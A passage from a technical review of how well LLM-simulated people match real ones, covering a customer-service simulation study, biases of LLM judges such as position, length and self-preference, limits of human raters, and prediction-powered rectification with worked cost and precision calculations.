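| HumanLM | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 did best of the 31 models. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating customers, except among OpenAI's models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while its much stronger successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 61.7.

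The index compares averages over all customers, so it doesn't measure how customers differ from one another, which matters for social simulation. Suppose real customers are polite in 15% of their messages on average. A simulator whose customers are each polite in 15% of their messages would get a perfect score for politeness, even though the real average might come from a few customers who say "please" every time and many who never do.

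### What the simulated customers did differently

In one task, a customer called Daiki Johnson wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for his name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". GPT-4o answered in full sentences, volunteered that it did not remember the order number, and thanked the agent at the end for handling everything. It needed three messages, compared with the participant's eight.

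Some simulators also gave out too much information at once, and an agent that receives everything at the start never has to work out what is missing. UserLM-8B, which was trained specifically to write as a user, averaged 4.8 details, such as order numbers and email addresses, per message, compared with 2.6 for people.

People were blunter than simulators when things went wrong. In an airline task where the agent kept opening the wrong booking, the participant wrote "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o apologised, asked for help and approved adding three bags to a booking that the agent had just said was for a different trip. Across all tasks, GPT-4o proposed a change of approach in 19.1% of its messages and people in 8.4%. Simulators also used less accusatory language. However, these rates come from word lists applied to every message, and Zhou and colleagues point out that they did not check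 whether each match followed a mistake by the agent.

The simulators sometimes erred in opposite directions. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did (14.6% of messages against 7.3%), while UserLM-8B expressed it less than half as often as people did.

The service agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human customers. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, completing up to 77.8%. A company that tested its agent only on simulated customers would therefore overestimate how well it performs with human ones.

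### Specialised simulators and a longer prompt

The last four models in the table were trained for role-play or to write like people, and none of them closed the gap. The agent succeeded less often with these four than with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions, and the low index scores support that explanation. An agent can fail because a simulated customer forgets what it wanted to return, so a lower success rate doesn't necessarily mean that the customers are realistically difficult.

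The ordinary Qwen2.5-7B beat all four, so small size does not fully explain their low scores. HumanLike-7B, a version of that model with extra training to sound human, scored almost ten points lower. The HumanLM model had learned from opinions on Reddit, where a person writes one considered comment and leaves. Its worst score, 19.5, is for how it gives out information over a conversation, which it could hardly have learned from such comments. None of the four was trained on the 451 participants' conversations, because Zhou and colleagues kept those for testing. They suggest training on a separate collection.

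They also tried telling a simulator what they had found, by prompting GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration after errors. In 50 tasks, polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and the share of messages with dashes rose from 59% to 73%, compared with 1.7% for people. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, so listing human habits in the prompt was evidently not enough, though this was a small experiment with one prompt and better prompts may exist.

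### How GPT-5.1 rated the service

After each conversation, the participants rated the service agent, and GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations. GPT-5.1's average rating of how human-like the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher than the participants'. The possible answers were no, partially and yes, so this difference is more than half the distance from no to yes. GPT-5.1 also rated willingness to use the agent again 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale. It rated task success slightly lower than the participants did, by 0.15 points.

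GPT-5.1 was rating the service agent here, not a simulated person, so 1.11 can't be used to estimate how far a judge would overrate a simulated job seeker. The survey is closer to a product review than to a check of fidelity. Still, the largest error was on the question most relevant to simulators, whether the text seems to come from a human. The participants who found the agent robotic had just spent several minutes dealing with it, while GPT-5.1 had only the record of the conversation, as a judge of simulated people usually does.

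The errors also differ in direction from question to question, so each question needs its own comparison with people. GPT-5.1 rates human-likeness higher than people do, but subtracting that difference from all its scores would make those for task success less accurate.

GPT-5.1 and the agent's GPT-5.2 come from the same company, so a preference for related models may have made GPT-5.1's ratings more generous. This preference is unlikely to fully explain the generosity, because Zhou and colleagues report that other models' ratings generally showed similar patterns.

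A judge that scores every output too high by the same amount does little harm in training with GRPO, but it distorts evaluation, where the level of the score matters. Biases that favour one output over another affect both training and evaluation. The best documented concern the order of the answers, their length and their resemblance to the judge's own writing.

### The order of the answers

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) showed four LLM judges pairs of summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to pick a winner each time. In 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout, the judge picked the same position both times, so the order alone decided which summary won.

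The layout largely determined whether judges favoured the first or the second summary. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. When the article came after them, it chose the first both times in 7% of pairs and the second both times in 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. A researcher who puts a job seeker's profile above two possible actions may therefore get a different bias from one who puts it below them.

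*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on general chatbot answers and found large differences in position bias. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, each position won almost exactly half the time, while with Qwen 3 8B one position won 69% of the time. Qwen was also among the most consistent judges when rerun on the same prompt, so a repeatability test alone would have made it look excellent.

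A judge that shows little position bias in one test may show much more in another. When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the judge in Norman and colleagues' test, one position won 54% of the time. When the same model compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), its answer depended on the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of these it chose whichever text came second in both orders, and in only one did it choose whichever came first.

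The standard remedy for order bias is to ask the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count the verdict only if it stays the same. This doubles the number of judgements, but discarding the verdicts that change loses little. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), judges agreed with the correct answer on 47% to 51% of the pairs where reversing the order changed the verdict, which is about chance. On the other pairs they were right 60% to 69% of the time, so consistent verdicts are more reliable but still wrong about a third of the time.

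Turing-RL uses a method that takes less compute, putting the real and simulated replies in random order. This stops the simulator from benefiting from position bias on average, but each individual reward still depends partly on luck. HumanLM's judge scores four outputs in one call, where position could also matter. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) gives some idea of how much. Its judges ranked five answers at a time, and an answer's chance of coming first ranged from 17.9% to 22.4% depending on its place in the list, compared with 20% for an unbiased judge. Shuffling is probably enough to handle a bias of that size.

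Letting judges declare a tie, without other changes, made Zarei and colleagues' judges less consistent in six of eight settings, because many called a pair equal in one order and named a winner in the other. Allowing ties worked when the judge also had to write an analysis of both summaries on each criterion before deciding. Together, the two changes cut disagreement between the orders by 44% to 65%, compared with judging by criterion without either.

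The drawback was that the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Collecting pairs for DPO this way would take roughly three to eleven comparisons per usable pair. Zarei and colleagues had no human ratings, so they can't tell whether people would also have called the tied summaries equal.

### Length

When Zarei and colleagues left the summaries at their original lengths, the longer one won 74% of the time, though winners were on average only 13 or 14 words longer. They then had the models rewrite each summary until a program measured it at close to 10% of the article's length. After that, winners were on average about one word longer, and the longer summary won 57% of the time.

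Norman and colleagues found almost no such bias. In all 21 of their judges, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011, compared with about 0.25 for Zarei and colleagues' original summaries. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-oss-120b served as judges in both studies, so much of the difference must come from the texts, the instructions and the way of measuring, rather than from newer judges. Perhaps an extra sentence is more likely to add something useful to a short summary than to a chatbot's long answer, in which case some of the 74% is not bias.

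It would be better to compare the lengths of the simulator's answers with those of real people in the same situation, and to treat a rise during training as a warning, than to make all the outputs equally long. Simulated people's answers ought to vary in length, as real people's do. A real customer's "I am not sure" is short because she has nothing more to say. Using human raters doesn't remove the length bias, since earlier research that Zarei and colleagues cite found that people also consider longer summaries better.

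### The judge's own style

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) uses criteria that leave very little room for taste, such as a rule that an answer must contain no commas. A program can check this rule and so show when a judge has passed an answer that failed. For each judge, Pombal and colleagues divided the rate of such mistakes on its own answers by the rate on answers from unrelated models. If a judge wrongly passed 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures, the ratio would be 1.5.

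On instructions such as "use no commas", 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, though only two of the results were statistically significant. On programming tasks, most ratios were clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 20 makes the problem look worse than it is, because GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts there and the ratio compares two small error rates. On medical conversations, where the criteria include things such as tone, self-preference shifted models' scores by up to 10 points out of 100. The reference there was the majority vote of five LLMs, not human judgments.

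A judge may choose its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell the answer is wrong. If it could, it might not have given that answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question. On one set of general requests, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 37.6% of being the better choice, only 4.9 percentage points more than it gave other models' inferior answers. Gemma 2 9B gave its own 43.5%, which was 22.9 points more than it gave the others. Across their reproductions of four earlier studies, this kind of uncertainty explained an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the results stayed statistically significant.

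So the bias exists but is often much smaller than the older figures suggest. The two papers conflict less than their titles do, because Pombal and colleagues' ratio already compares the judge's mistakes on its own outputs with its mistakes on other models' outputs.

In the experiments on simulators, the judge seldom rates its own text, but it may rate a simulator that has learned to imitate that text. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies text style and the judge's later training data as two factors in self-preference. None of these studies directly measured whether a judge favours a simulator that imitates it.

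There are several remedies, each with a drawback:

- **A judge from another family.** *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one family of models for evaluation only, but adds that the bias may persist.
- **A panel of judges.** On the instructions that a program could check, the majority vote of five judges from different families reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' test without removing it. It multiplies the cost by five.
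- **Scoring outputs one at a time.** Self-preference was considerably worse when judges compared two answers directly. Unfortunately, direct comparison is also what Turing-RL depends on.
- **Disguising the author.** In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), replacing just two words with synonyms made judges less able to recognise their own answers and less likely to prefer them when they were wrong. With simulated people, the altered copy should go only to the judge, and not at all if the person's choice of words is what the judge has to assess.
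- **Reasoning before the verdict.** *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that this reduced harmful self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found only limited evidence that it did, and Pombal and colleagues found no benefit from more reasoning on the checkable instructions.

All these checks cost much less than a panel of human raters. But an LLM judge can pass them all and still lack enough knowledge of people, as the use of LLM judges in role-play shows.

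### Telling who is speaking

A judge that decides whether a line suits a character should at least be able to tell which character would say it. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests this. The judge reads two lines of dialogue, learns who spoke the first, and chooses the second speaker from four candidates with detailed profiles. Most of the 28,565 items come from 771 English novels, and others come from Chinese screenplays. A third group comes from videos in which an expert explains a subject to people ranging from a child to a fellow expert. For these items, the judge chooses among five levels of knowledge.

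The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly 68.8% of the time. Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8%.

In one item, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand how important something is, and says that he wants to know what another boy is up to. The reply tells him he is getting obsessed. The right answer is Ron, but a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro chose Hermione because the reply was measured and logical. The researchers consider Harry's thought about Ron unambiguous. It is a strong clue but not quite proof, because Harry could be thinking about Ron while talking to Hermione. The model's explanation doesn't mention this clue and relies entirely on how each character usually sounds.

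The 22-point gap is hard to interpret because the models and the people answered different selections of items. The researchers had removed every item on which another LLM, Qwen-max, gave the correct speaker more than 50% confidence, which left 28,565 of over 110,000 items, so models would do better on ordinary dialogue. The volunteers received only items on which the model DeepSeek-R1 had been confidently wrong. It isn't clear which side this selection helped. The researchers think it put people at a disadvantage because these were the hard cases, but an item that a model gets wrong may be easy for a person, as the researchers believe the one with Ron is. The volunteers were also undergraduates and doctoral students with unlimited time, not typical crowd workers. The models are from 2025, so the gap may have narrowed since.

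Reasoning models were better judges than other models. Two models with extra training on role-play were worse judges than the models they came from, so skill at playing a character evidently doesn't make a model good at recognising one.

### What goes wrong with human raters

Human raters get less scrutiny than LLM judges, although most of the same questions apply to them. In the persona experiment, pairs of raters agreed on whether a line was consistent only 71% to 75% of the time. Zarei and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which people scored identical summaries inconsistently, which can't reflect a difference of opinion about the texts. But some disagreement does reflect real differences. In the customer service study, even the three groups of participants reached only 87.4 when compared with one another on communication style. Averaging over several raters removes both carelessness and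 real differences.

Careless participants are common enough to matter. In the 451-person study, one author checked 51 sessions by hand and failed 11 of them (22%) for poor role-playing or survey answers. With so few sessions, the true share could be from about 12% to 35%. The researchers then had GPT-5 check the sessions and kept only those it passed. Among the 51 sessions checked by hand, GPT-5 accepted 2 of the 11 bad ones and rejected 6 of the 40 good ones.

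So an LLM helped decide which people counted as the human standard. The six errors may have been random. But if GPT-5 tended to reject participants who were terse, confused or uncooperative, the remaining participants would behave a little more like simulators than real customers do, and every simulator's score would be slightly too high. Comparing how participants behaved in the rejected good sessions and the accepted ones would show whether this happened, but it would require many more than six rejected sessions.

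Some participants may also have had an LLM write for them. GPT-5 was instructed to look for signs of this in the survey answers, but Zhou and colleagues don't report how often it found any. Even a modest amount would distort the comparison. Suppose that 10% of the supposedly human messages came from an LLM as polite as GPT-4o. The recorded 15.3% politeness would then be an average of 49% in those messages and 11.6% in the rest, and GPT-4o's similarity score for politeness should have been 38, not 48. LLM use is harder to detect when raters only choose between two replies, because there is no text to inspect. If raters had an LLM choose for them, the human check would become a second LLM judge without anyone knowing.

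Fatigue is just as plausible, and its size is just as uncertain. Neither the customer service study nor PersonaEval reports whether people did worse as they went on, even though each volunteer in PersonaEval worked through 50 items. In the Turing-RL test, hurried crowd workers often did worse than the judge at spotting real replies, but haste and tiredness would look the same in the results. Measuring fatigue requires no extra raters if each person sees the items in random order. The 360 people in the Turing-RL test made ten judgements each, so one could compare each person's first judgement with their last. The margin of error on the difference would be about 7 percentage points, small enough to reveal a serious decline.

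The participants in the 451-person study all lived in the United States, 89% gave English as their main language, and 66% were white. Customers elsewhere may complain differently, or not at all. More importantly, the participants were playing customers who wanted to return an air purifier. Like the simulators, they worked from a written description, and they had no money at stake and a survey to complete afterwards. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this limit. People who are really missing a refund might be much ruder than the participants, in which case the simulators are even further from real customers than the index suggests.

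Even attentive, well-chosen raters can judge whether simulated behaviour is plausible when the researcher wants to know whether it is faithful to the real user. In the Turing-RL test, people picked the simulated chat message as the real one 57% of the time, so the simulator matched their idea of the user better than the user did. More raters of the same kind would only have made the 57% estimate more precise.

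Raters can also be wrong about whether a task succeeded. τ-bench has a program that checks whether the airline's or shop's database ends up in the right state. Of the conversations that the program failed, people considered 70.6% successful, and of those it passed, they considered 33% unsuccessful or only partly successful. Zhou and colleagues blame the program because it can't recognise acceptable alternative solutions, and other researchers have found faults in some of the tasks. But a customer can't easily tell when the agent has changed the wrong database entry, so a disagreement is a reason to read the conversation before deciding which side is right.

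### Simulators trained to give ratings

When an ordinary LLM's ratings differ from people's, one option is to train it on what people did next. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues did this in *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (October 2026), using simulators of people who use AI assistants. Before each message, their simulator writes a short private assessment of the assistant's last answer. It contains a thought, a rating from 1 to 5, a judgement of whether the assistant followed the instructions, a prediction of whether the user will criticise, praise or carry on, and a few words of feedback.

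The simulators learned by SFT from about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Users don't normally record what they think of each answer, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred their assessments from the conversation, including what the user wrote next. If the user complained that some code didn't run, a low rating was a reasonable guess. But in 85% of the messages users neither criticised nor praised anything, which often left much less evidence, since a user who moves on to another question may be satisfied or may have given up.

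Naous and colleagues tested simulators against real ratings from 909 conversations. In each, a person had worked with an AI assistant on mathematics or on writing a document, then rated the assistant. The simulator rated the assistant after every answer, and the researchers correlated the average of these ratings with the person's rating. They compared each trained simulator with an ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size that was only prompted.

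| Size of model | Prompt only | Trained | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.244 | 0.384 | 0.140 | 0.067 to 0.214 |
| 12 billion | 0.295 | 0.401 | 0.106 | 0.039 to 0.174 |
| 27 billion | 0.343 | 0.383 | 0.040 | −0.019 to 0.100 |

The gains are statistically significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. Models from the Qwen family showed the same pattern. Training brought models of every size to about the same level, which the larger ones had nearly reached without it. The method therefore suits someone who needs a small, cheap model, but it is doubtful whether it would improve a leading one. The ceiling may come from the inferred labels or from the human ratings, since only one person rated each conversation and another might have rated it differently.

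Learning to rate made the simulators slightly less likely to criticise the assistant when the real user had done so. At all three sizes, simulators trained with private assessments did this less often than those trained on the messages alone. For the largest simulator, the rate was 56% with private assessments and 61% without them. Simulated customers already complain too little, so this makes the problem slightly worse.

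Naous and colleagues also used the ratings to train an assistant. It satisfied 41.4% of the requirements in a set of test tasks, compared with 41.1% for an assistant trained on a separate judge's ratings, a difference well within the variation between runs. Training without the judge took less than half as much computing. As in the customer service study, the ratings are of an assistant, so they could stand in for a simulated customer's satisfaction, but a researcher couldn't use them to check whether the customer is realistic.

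The correlations don't depend on the general level of the ratings, so we also can't tell from them whether the trained simulators rate less generously than GPT-5.1 did. Naous and colleagues could check this by comparing the simulators' average rating with people's in the same 909 conversations.

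## How much fidelity a limited number of human labels can buy

If an LLM judge and a group of people rate the same cases, the difference between their averages shows the judge's average bias. In *rectification*, researchers subtract that difference from the judge's average on thousands of cases that people haven't rated. The best-known form, *prediction-powered inference*, also gives a margin of error, so researchers who follow the usual advice to have people recheck a subset of tasks can calculate how large the subset needs to be.

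### Subtracting the judge's error

Suppose a judge approves or rejects 1,000 actions from a simulated labour market. On another 100 actions, a random sample from the same simulation, both the judge and a human rater give a verdict. If approval counts as 1 and rejection as 0, the rectified estimate of the share that people would approve is

judge's mean on the 1,000 + mean of (human verdict − judge's verdict) on the 100

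In this invented case, the judge approves 80% of the 1,000. The verdicts on the other 100 are as follows.

| | People approve | People reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge approves | 60 | 18 | 78 |
| Judge rejects | 4 | 18 | 22 |
| Total | 64 | 36 | 100 |

The judge approves 14 more actions than people do, so the estimate is 80% − 14 points = 66%.

The method has no systematic error even if the judge is very biased, provided that both sets of actions come from the same simulation. Ye, Zhao and Wang (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, give the extreme case of a model whose predictions are always too low by the same amount. Its average error may be large, but subtracting a constant removes it completely. Only errors that vary from case to case make the estimate less precise. For N actions with the judge's verdict alone and n with both verdicts, the variance is

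Var(judge) / N + Var(human − judge) / n

The first term is 0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000 = 0.00016. In the second, the difference between the verdicts is −1 for 18 actions, +1 for 4 and 0 for the rest, so its variance is 0.22 − 0.14² = 0.2004. Dividing this by 100 and adding the first term gives 0.00216. The 100 human verdicts alone have a variance of 0.64 × 0.36 / 100 = 0.00230, which is only 6% higher. Adding the judge's verdicts to 100 human ratings therefore gives about the same precision as 106 human ratings alone.

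The corrected estimate has a margin of error of 9.1 points, compared with 9.4 for the human ratings alone. The judge's uncorrected figure of 80% has a margin of 2.5 points, but it is probably about 14 points too high.

### Giving the judge less weight

The plain method takes the judge's verdicts at full strength. If the judge is erratic, the result can be less precise than ignoring it altogether. *PPI++* (2023) solves this with a weight, λ:

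human mean on the 100 + λ · (judge's mean on the 1,000 − judge's mean on the 100)

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 it is just the human average. The most precise result comes from

λ = Cov(human, judge) / ((1 + n/N) · Var(judge))

In the example, the covariance is 0.60 − 0.78 × 0.64 = 0.1008 and the judge's variance is 0.78 × 0.22 = 0.1716, so λ = 0.1008 / (1.1 × 0.1716) = 0.53. The estimate becomes 0.64 + 0.53 × 0.02, or 65.1%. Its variance is

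(Var(human) / n) · (1 − ρ² · N / (N + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, here 0.51. The second bracket comes to 0.766, so the 100 human ratings are now worth 100 / 0.766, or about 130.

More judge verdicts would hardly help. As N grows, N / (N + n) approaches 1, and the 100 ratings are worth at most 100 / (1 − ρ²), or about 135 ratings. The correlation ρ is also uncertain because it comes from only 100 pairs of verdicts. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.35 to 0.64, which would make the 100 ratings worth between 112 and 159.

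### What the ratings cost

Lambert's prices for 2026 start at $1 for a human rating and go up to $0.01 for a judge call. At those prices, the 100 human ratings in the example cost $100 and the judge's 1,100 verdicts cost $11. The weighted method adds the equivalent of 30 ratings, worth $30, which is more than the judge costs. The plain method adds the equivalent of 6, worth about $6, which is less than the judge costs. If a human rating costs $10 instead, both methods are worthwhile.

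The next table shows how many human ratings the weighted method would need to reach different levels of precision. It assumes a judge as good as the one in the example and ten actions rated only by the judge for every action that a person rates.

| Margin of error | Human ratings alone | Human ratings with a judge | Cost without a judge | Cost with a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 89 | 68 | $89 | $75 |
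| 5 points | 355 | 272 | $355 | $302 |
| 2 points | 2,213 | 1,696 | $2,213 | $1,883 |
| 1 point | 8,852 | 6,784 | $8,852 | $7,530 |

Using the judge reduces the cost by about 15%. Accepting a margin of 5 points instead of 2 reduces it by 84%, so the first decision is how precise the answer has to be. GenSim found systematic human checks too costly, but estimating a single approval rate to within 5 points would have cost about $300 on these assumptions.

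Measuring whether training has improved a simulator costs more, because errors in the before and after estimates both affect the difference. Estimating the change to within 5 points takes about 1,090 human ratings in total, which cost roughly $1,200. Using the same prompts before and after could reduce the number needed.

Both halves of that comparison need new ratings, because the judge's error can change during training. In SOTOPIA-π, a correction measured before training would have left the fully trained model's score 1.06 points too high.

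### When a judge saves at most half the labels

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, asked how much any method of this kind could save. They first proved that when verdicts are either 1 or 0, no unbiased method is more precise than the weighted one. Their main theorem then says that a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half if

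0.5 ≤ agreement ≤ model's score

*Agreement* is how often the judge's verdict matches the correct label, and the *model's score* is the share of its outputs that those labels mark as good. Under this condition ρ² is at most 0.5, so adding judge verdicts to 100 human labels, however many verdicts there are, gives an estimate at most as precise as 200 human labels would give alone.

Suppose a good simulator produces only 10 bad actions in every 100, and a judge gives the right verdict on 90. The judge might catch all 10 bad actions and wrongly reject 10 good ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 100 human ratings with the judge's help are worth at most 180 without it. A judge that approved everything would also be right 90% of the time, but its verdicts would be useless. When bad actions are as rare as the judge's mistakes, a rejection is weak evidence that an action is bad.

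The theorem assumes that people label a random sample, that the method uses only the verdicts without modelling how they depend on the individual case, and that the judge's verdicts are binary. Dorner and colleagues prove a similar limit for the weighted method when the judge gives probabilities instead. The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the model. If it makes half as many, for instance, 100 labels could be worth up to 400.

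In the labour market example, the judge agrees with people on 78% of actions and people approve 64% of them, so the condition isn't met and the theorem doesn't limit the saving in labels to half. The weak correlation still limits it to about a quarter. If the simulator improved until people approved 85% of its actions and the judge stayed the same, the condition would be met. Judges therefore become less useful for saving labels as simulators improve relative to them, unless recognising a believable job seeker is much easier than imitating one.

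Dorner and colleagues also measured the correlations on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers. The possible reduction in human labels stayed below half except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU, the reduction was often far smaller. Newer judges may correlate better with human labels, but the theorem applies to them too.

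High agreement does not guarantee an accurate average either. A judge that agrees with people 88% of the time, as the persona consistency judge did on patients' lines, could still give an average up to 12 points too high or too low. It could also score one simulator too high and another too low, so its ranking of the two would be certain only if their scores differed by more than 24 points.

The same formula applies when people stand in for better-informed people. If crowd-workers rate thousands of simulated patients and a clinician checks a few, the crowd-workers take the place of the LLM judge. If they agree with the clinician no more often than the clinician approves the simulator's output, their ratings can reduce the number of clinician ratings needed by at most half.

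### Three survey questions

If the human labels are approvals, rectification accurately estimates only plausibility. Estimating fidelity requires labels that record what real people said or did, such as survey answers. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025) had LLMs answer survey questions in place of American respondents. In the rectification formula, the simulated answers replace the judge's verdicts and the real answers replace the human verdicts.

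They used three questions:

- what people had eaten in the past 24 hours, from a national health survey of about 8,500 people, with an average of 1,766 kilocalories;
- whether people's standard of living was better or worse than their parents' had been at the same age, with 691 respondents;
- how well Supreme Court justices keep their political views out of major decisions, with 643 respondents.

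Krsteski and colleagues simulated answers in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and three open models with seven or eight billion parameters, then rectified each set with 100 human answers. In the table, the error is the difference between the estimated and real averages as a percentage of the real one. The last two columns show how many human answers would have given an estimate as precise as the rectified one.

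| How the model produced answers | Error, not rectified | Error, plain | Error, weighted | Worth, plain | Worth, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on earlier answers to the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% | 63 | 102 |
| Fine-tuned on other opinion questions | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% | 57 | 101 |
| Prompt with demographic details | 55.6% | 11.2% | 4.3% | 68 | 104 |
| Prompt with a persona based on earlier answers | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% | 64 | 107 |

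Without rectification, all four methods had a higher average error than a crude baseline that used the previous day's meals for the diet question and random answers for the other two. The baseline's average error was 24.1%. When the prompt contained only demographic details, the people Llama simulated ate over 5,500 kilocalories a day, about three times as much as real people. GPT-4o mini's error with the same kind of prompt was 18%.

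Weighted rectification reduced the average error to between 2.8% and 5.4%, far below the simulation's error, but most of the improvement came from the 100 real people. The average weight on the simulated answers was about 0.15 for the diet question, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court, so the final estimates were close to a plain average of the human answers. Adding thousands of simulated diets or several hundred simulated opinions to the 100 human answers was only as informative as having 101 to 107 human answers. The best result for a single question, on diet, was equivalent to 114 human answers.

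The plain method made 100 human answers only as useful as 57 to 68 would have been on their own. The simulated answers varied so erratically that including them at full weight added more noise than information. Averaging the 100 human answers and discarding the simulation would have worked better.

We can learn little from the order of the methods in the weighted column. Rectification removes systematic error, so the remaining 3% to 5% error probably comes mostly from which 100 people happened to answer, and the order might well change with another sample.

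Rectifying the overall average doesn't make every group's average more accurate. In a separate test on the diet question, Krsteski and colleagues shifted all the answers by the same amount. The error fell from 13.9% to 8.7% for men but rose from 4.6% to 7.3% for women. The error fell for all five ethnic and income groups they tested. A researcher who wants to compare men with women needs enough human answers from each to rectify each group's average separately.

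Rectification also doesn't make predictions about individuals more accurate. On average, the simulators' estimates of a person's daily intake were off by 815 to 1,418 kilocalories, depending on the method. Much of this error may be unavoidable. Among white women aged 66 to 70 who weighed 60 to 70 kilograms and followed no special diet, intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories, and these details don't show which women ate more.

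### Fine-tune with the labels or rectify with them?

A researcher can also use human answers to fine-tune the simulator before rectifying its output. Krsteski and colleagues tested how to divide 1,000 human answers to the diet question between the two uses. They used between 10% and 80% of the answers for fine-tuning and the rest for rectification, and repeated the procedure 100 times. The error was smallest when 20% went to fine-tuning. Larger shares gave more precise estimates on average, but with more error and much more variation between runs. For estimating a population average, they recommend using most of the answers for rectification.

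Ye and colleagues derived a rule for the split. Fine-tuning on s of n labels leaves n − s for rectification. They assume that the variance of the model's errors falls along a curve, a·s^(−α) + b, where b is the part that no amount of training removes. The best split then minimises

(a·s^(−α) + b) / (n − s)

To test the rule, they estimated the average score that professional critics had given to wines, using a model that predicted each score from the text of the review. The fitted curve had a = 11.06, α = 0.318 and b = 2.17. With 10,000 labels, the rule assigns 10.3% of them to fine-tuning. In the experiment, 10% was best, and anything from 5% to 20% did almost as well. With 1,000 labels, the same curve gives about 14%. For this value of α, the best share cannot exceed 24%, because the first few labels improve the model much more than later ones.

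The combination needed 48% to 54% fewer labels than a plain average of human scores. This is far better than the survey result, probably because the tasks differ so much in difficulty. It is easy to predict a wine's score from a review that calls it one of the great Rieslings. Most simulations of people are more like predicting what someone ate yesterday from their age and income, which is much harder.

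Part of the gain came from changing the goal of fine-tuning. Training usually minimises the average squared error, which includes any constant bias. Since rectification removes that bias, Ye and colleagues minimised only the variance of the errors, which reduced the variance of the final estimate by 22% to 42%. A model trained this way could be wrong by the same large amount every time, which is harmless if only the final estimate matters but would make the model a poor simulator.

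The same labels can't do both jobs at once, as Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond the Mean*. They used a Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. They set aside 74 respondents as a pilot sample and tried to reproduce the answers of the other 1,392.

One simulator, fine-tuned on the 74 people's answers, gave the false claims an average of 1.57, compared with 2.04 for real people. Rectification with the same answers changed this only to 1.58. The simulator had largely memorised them, so its error on them was close to zero and there was almost nothing to subtract. The solution is to measure the error on people kept out of training. With *cross-fitting*, researchers divide the labels into parts, fine-tune a separate copy of the model without each part, and use the part left out to measure that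 copy's error. This uses every label for both fine-tuning and measuring error, but requires more computing.

Rectification also made some good estimates worse. One prompted simulator had almost exactly the right averages, 2.02 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones, and rectification moved them to 2.11 and 3.07. All four prompted simulators ended up within 0.02 points of these values, whatever their starting point. This probably happened because the 74 people's averages were slightly off and largely determined the result. But a researcher with only those 74 answers could not have known that the first simulator was already right.

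### Correcting the number or the people

Rectification corrects an average but doesn't change the individual simulated answers, which Krsteski and colleagues list as a limitation. In the simulated labour market, the researcher learns that people would approve about 66% of the actions, but not which ones. The simulated woman who applied without a driving licence still has that application in her memory when the next round starts.

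Researchers could instead rectify the final result of a simulation, such as unemployment after 50 rounds, but each label would then have to come from a real labour market that had gone through the same events. No such labels exist for a new hiring rule, and even an old rule might provide them from only a handful of regions. Rectification is therefore most useful for questions that researchers can ask a sample of real people directly, using the simulation only to make the estimates from their answers more precise.

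Changing the agents' behaviour requires training. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using all the available answers for fine-tuning when researchers want to ask follow-up questions or measure several things. The fine-tuned agents can still be inaccurate, and researchers can't measure by how much if they have no answers left over. Holding back even 100 answers would let them estimate the average to within about 9 or 10 percentage points for a yes-or-no question.

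Choi and colleagues give some idea of how much answers from 74 people can help here. They scored each respondent on the ability to tell true claims from false ones. Their best simulator, which they fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers instead of writing them out, reproduced the spread of these scores much better than prompting did. Its scores for individuals correlated at 0.37 with the real ones, accounting for about 14% of the variation. A simulator that had seen none of the 74 people's answers, and rated one claim at a time, had reached 0.31.

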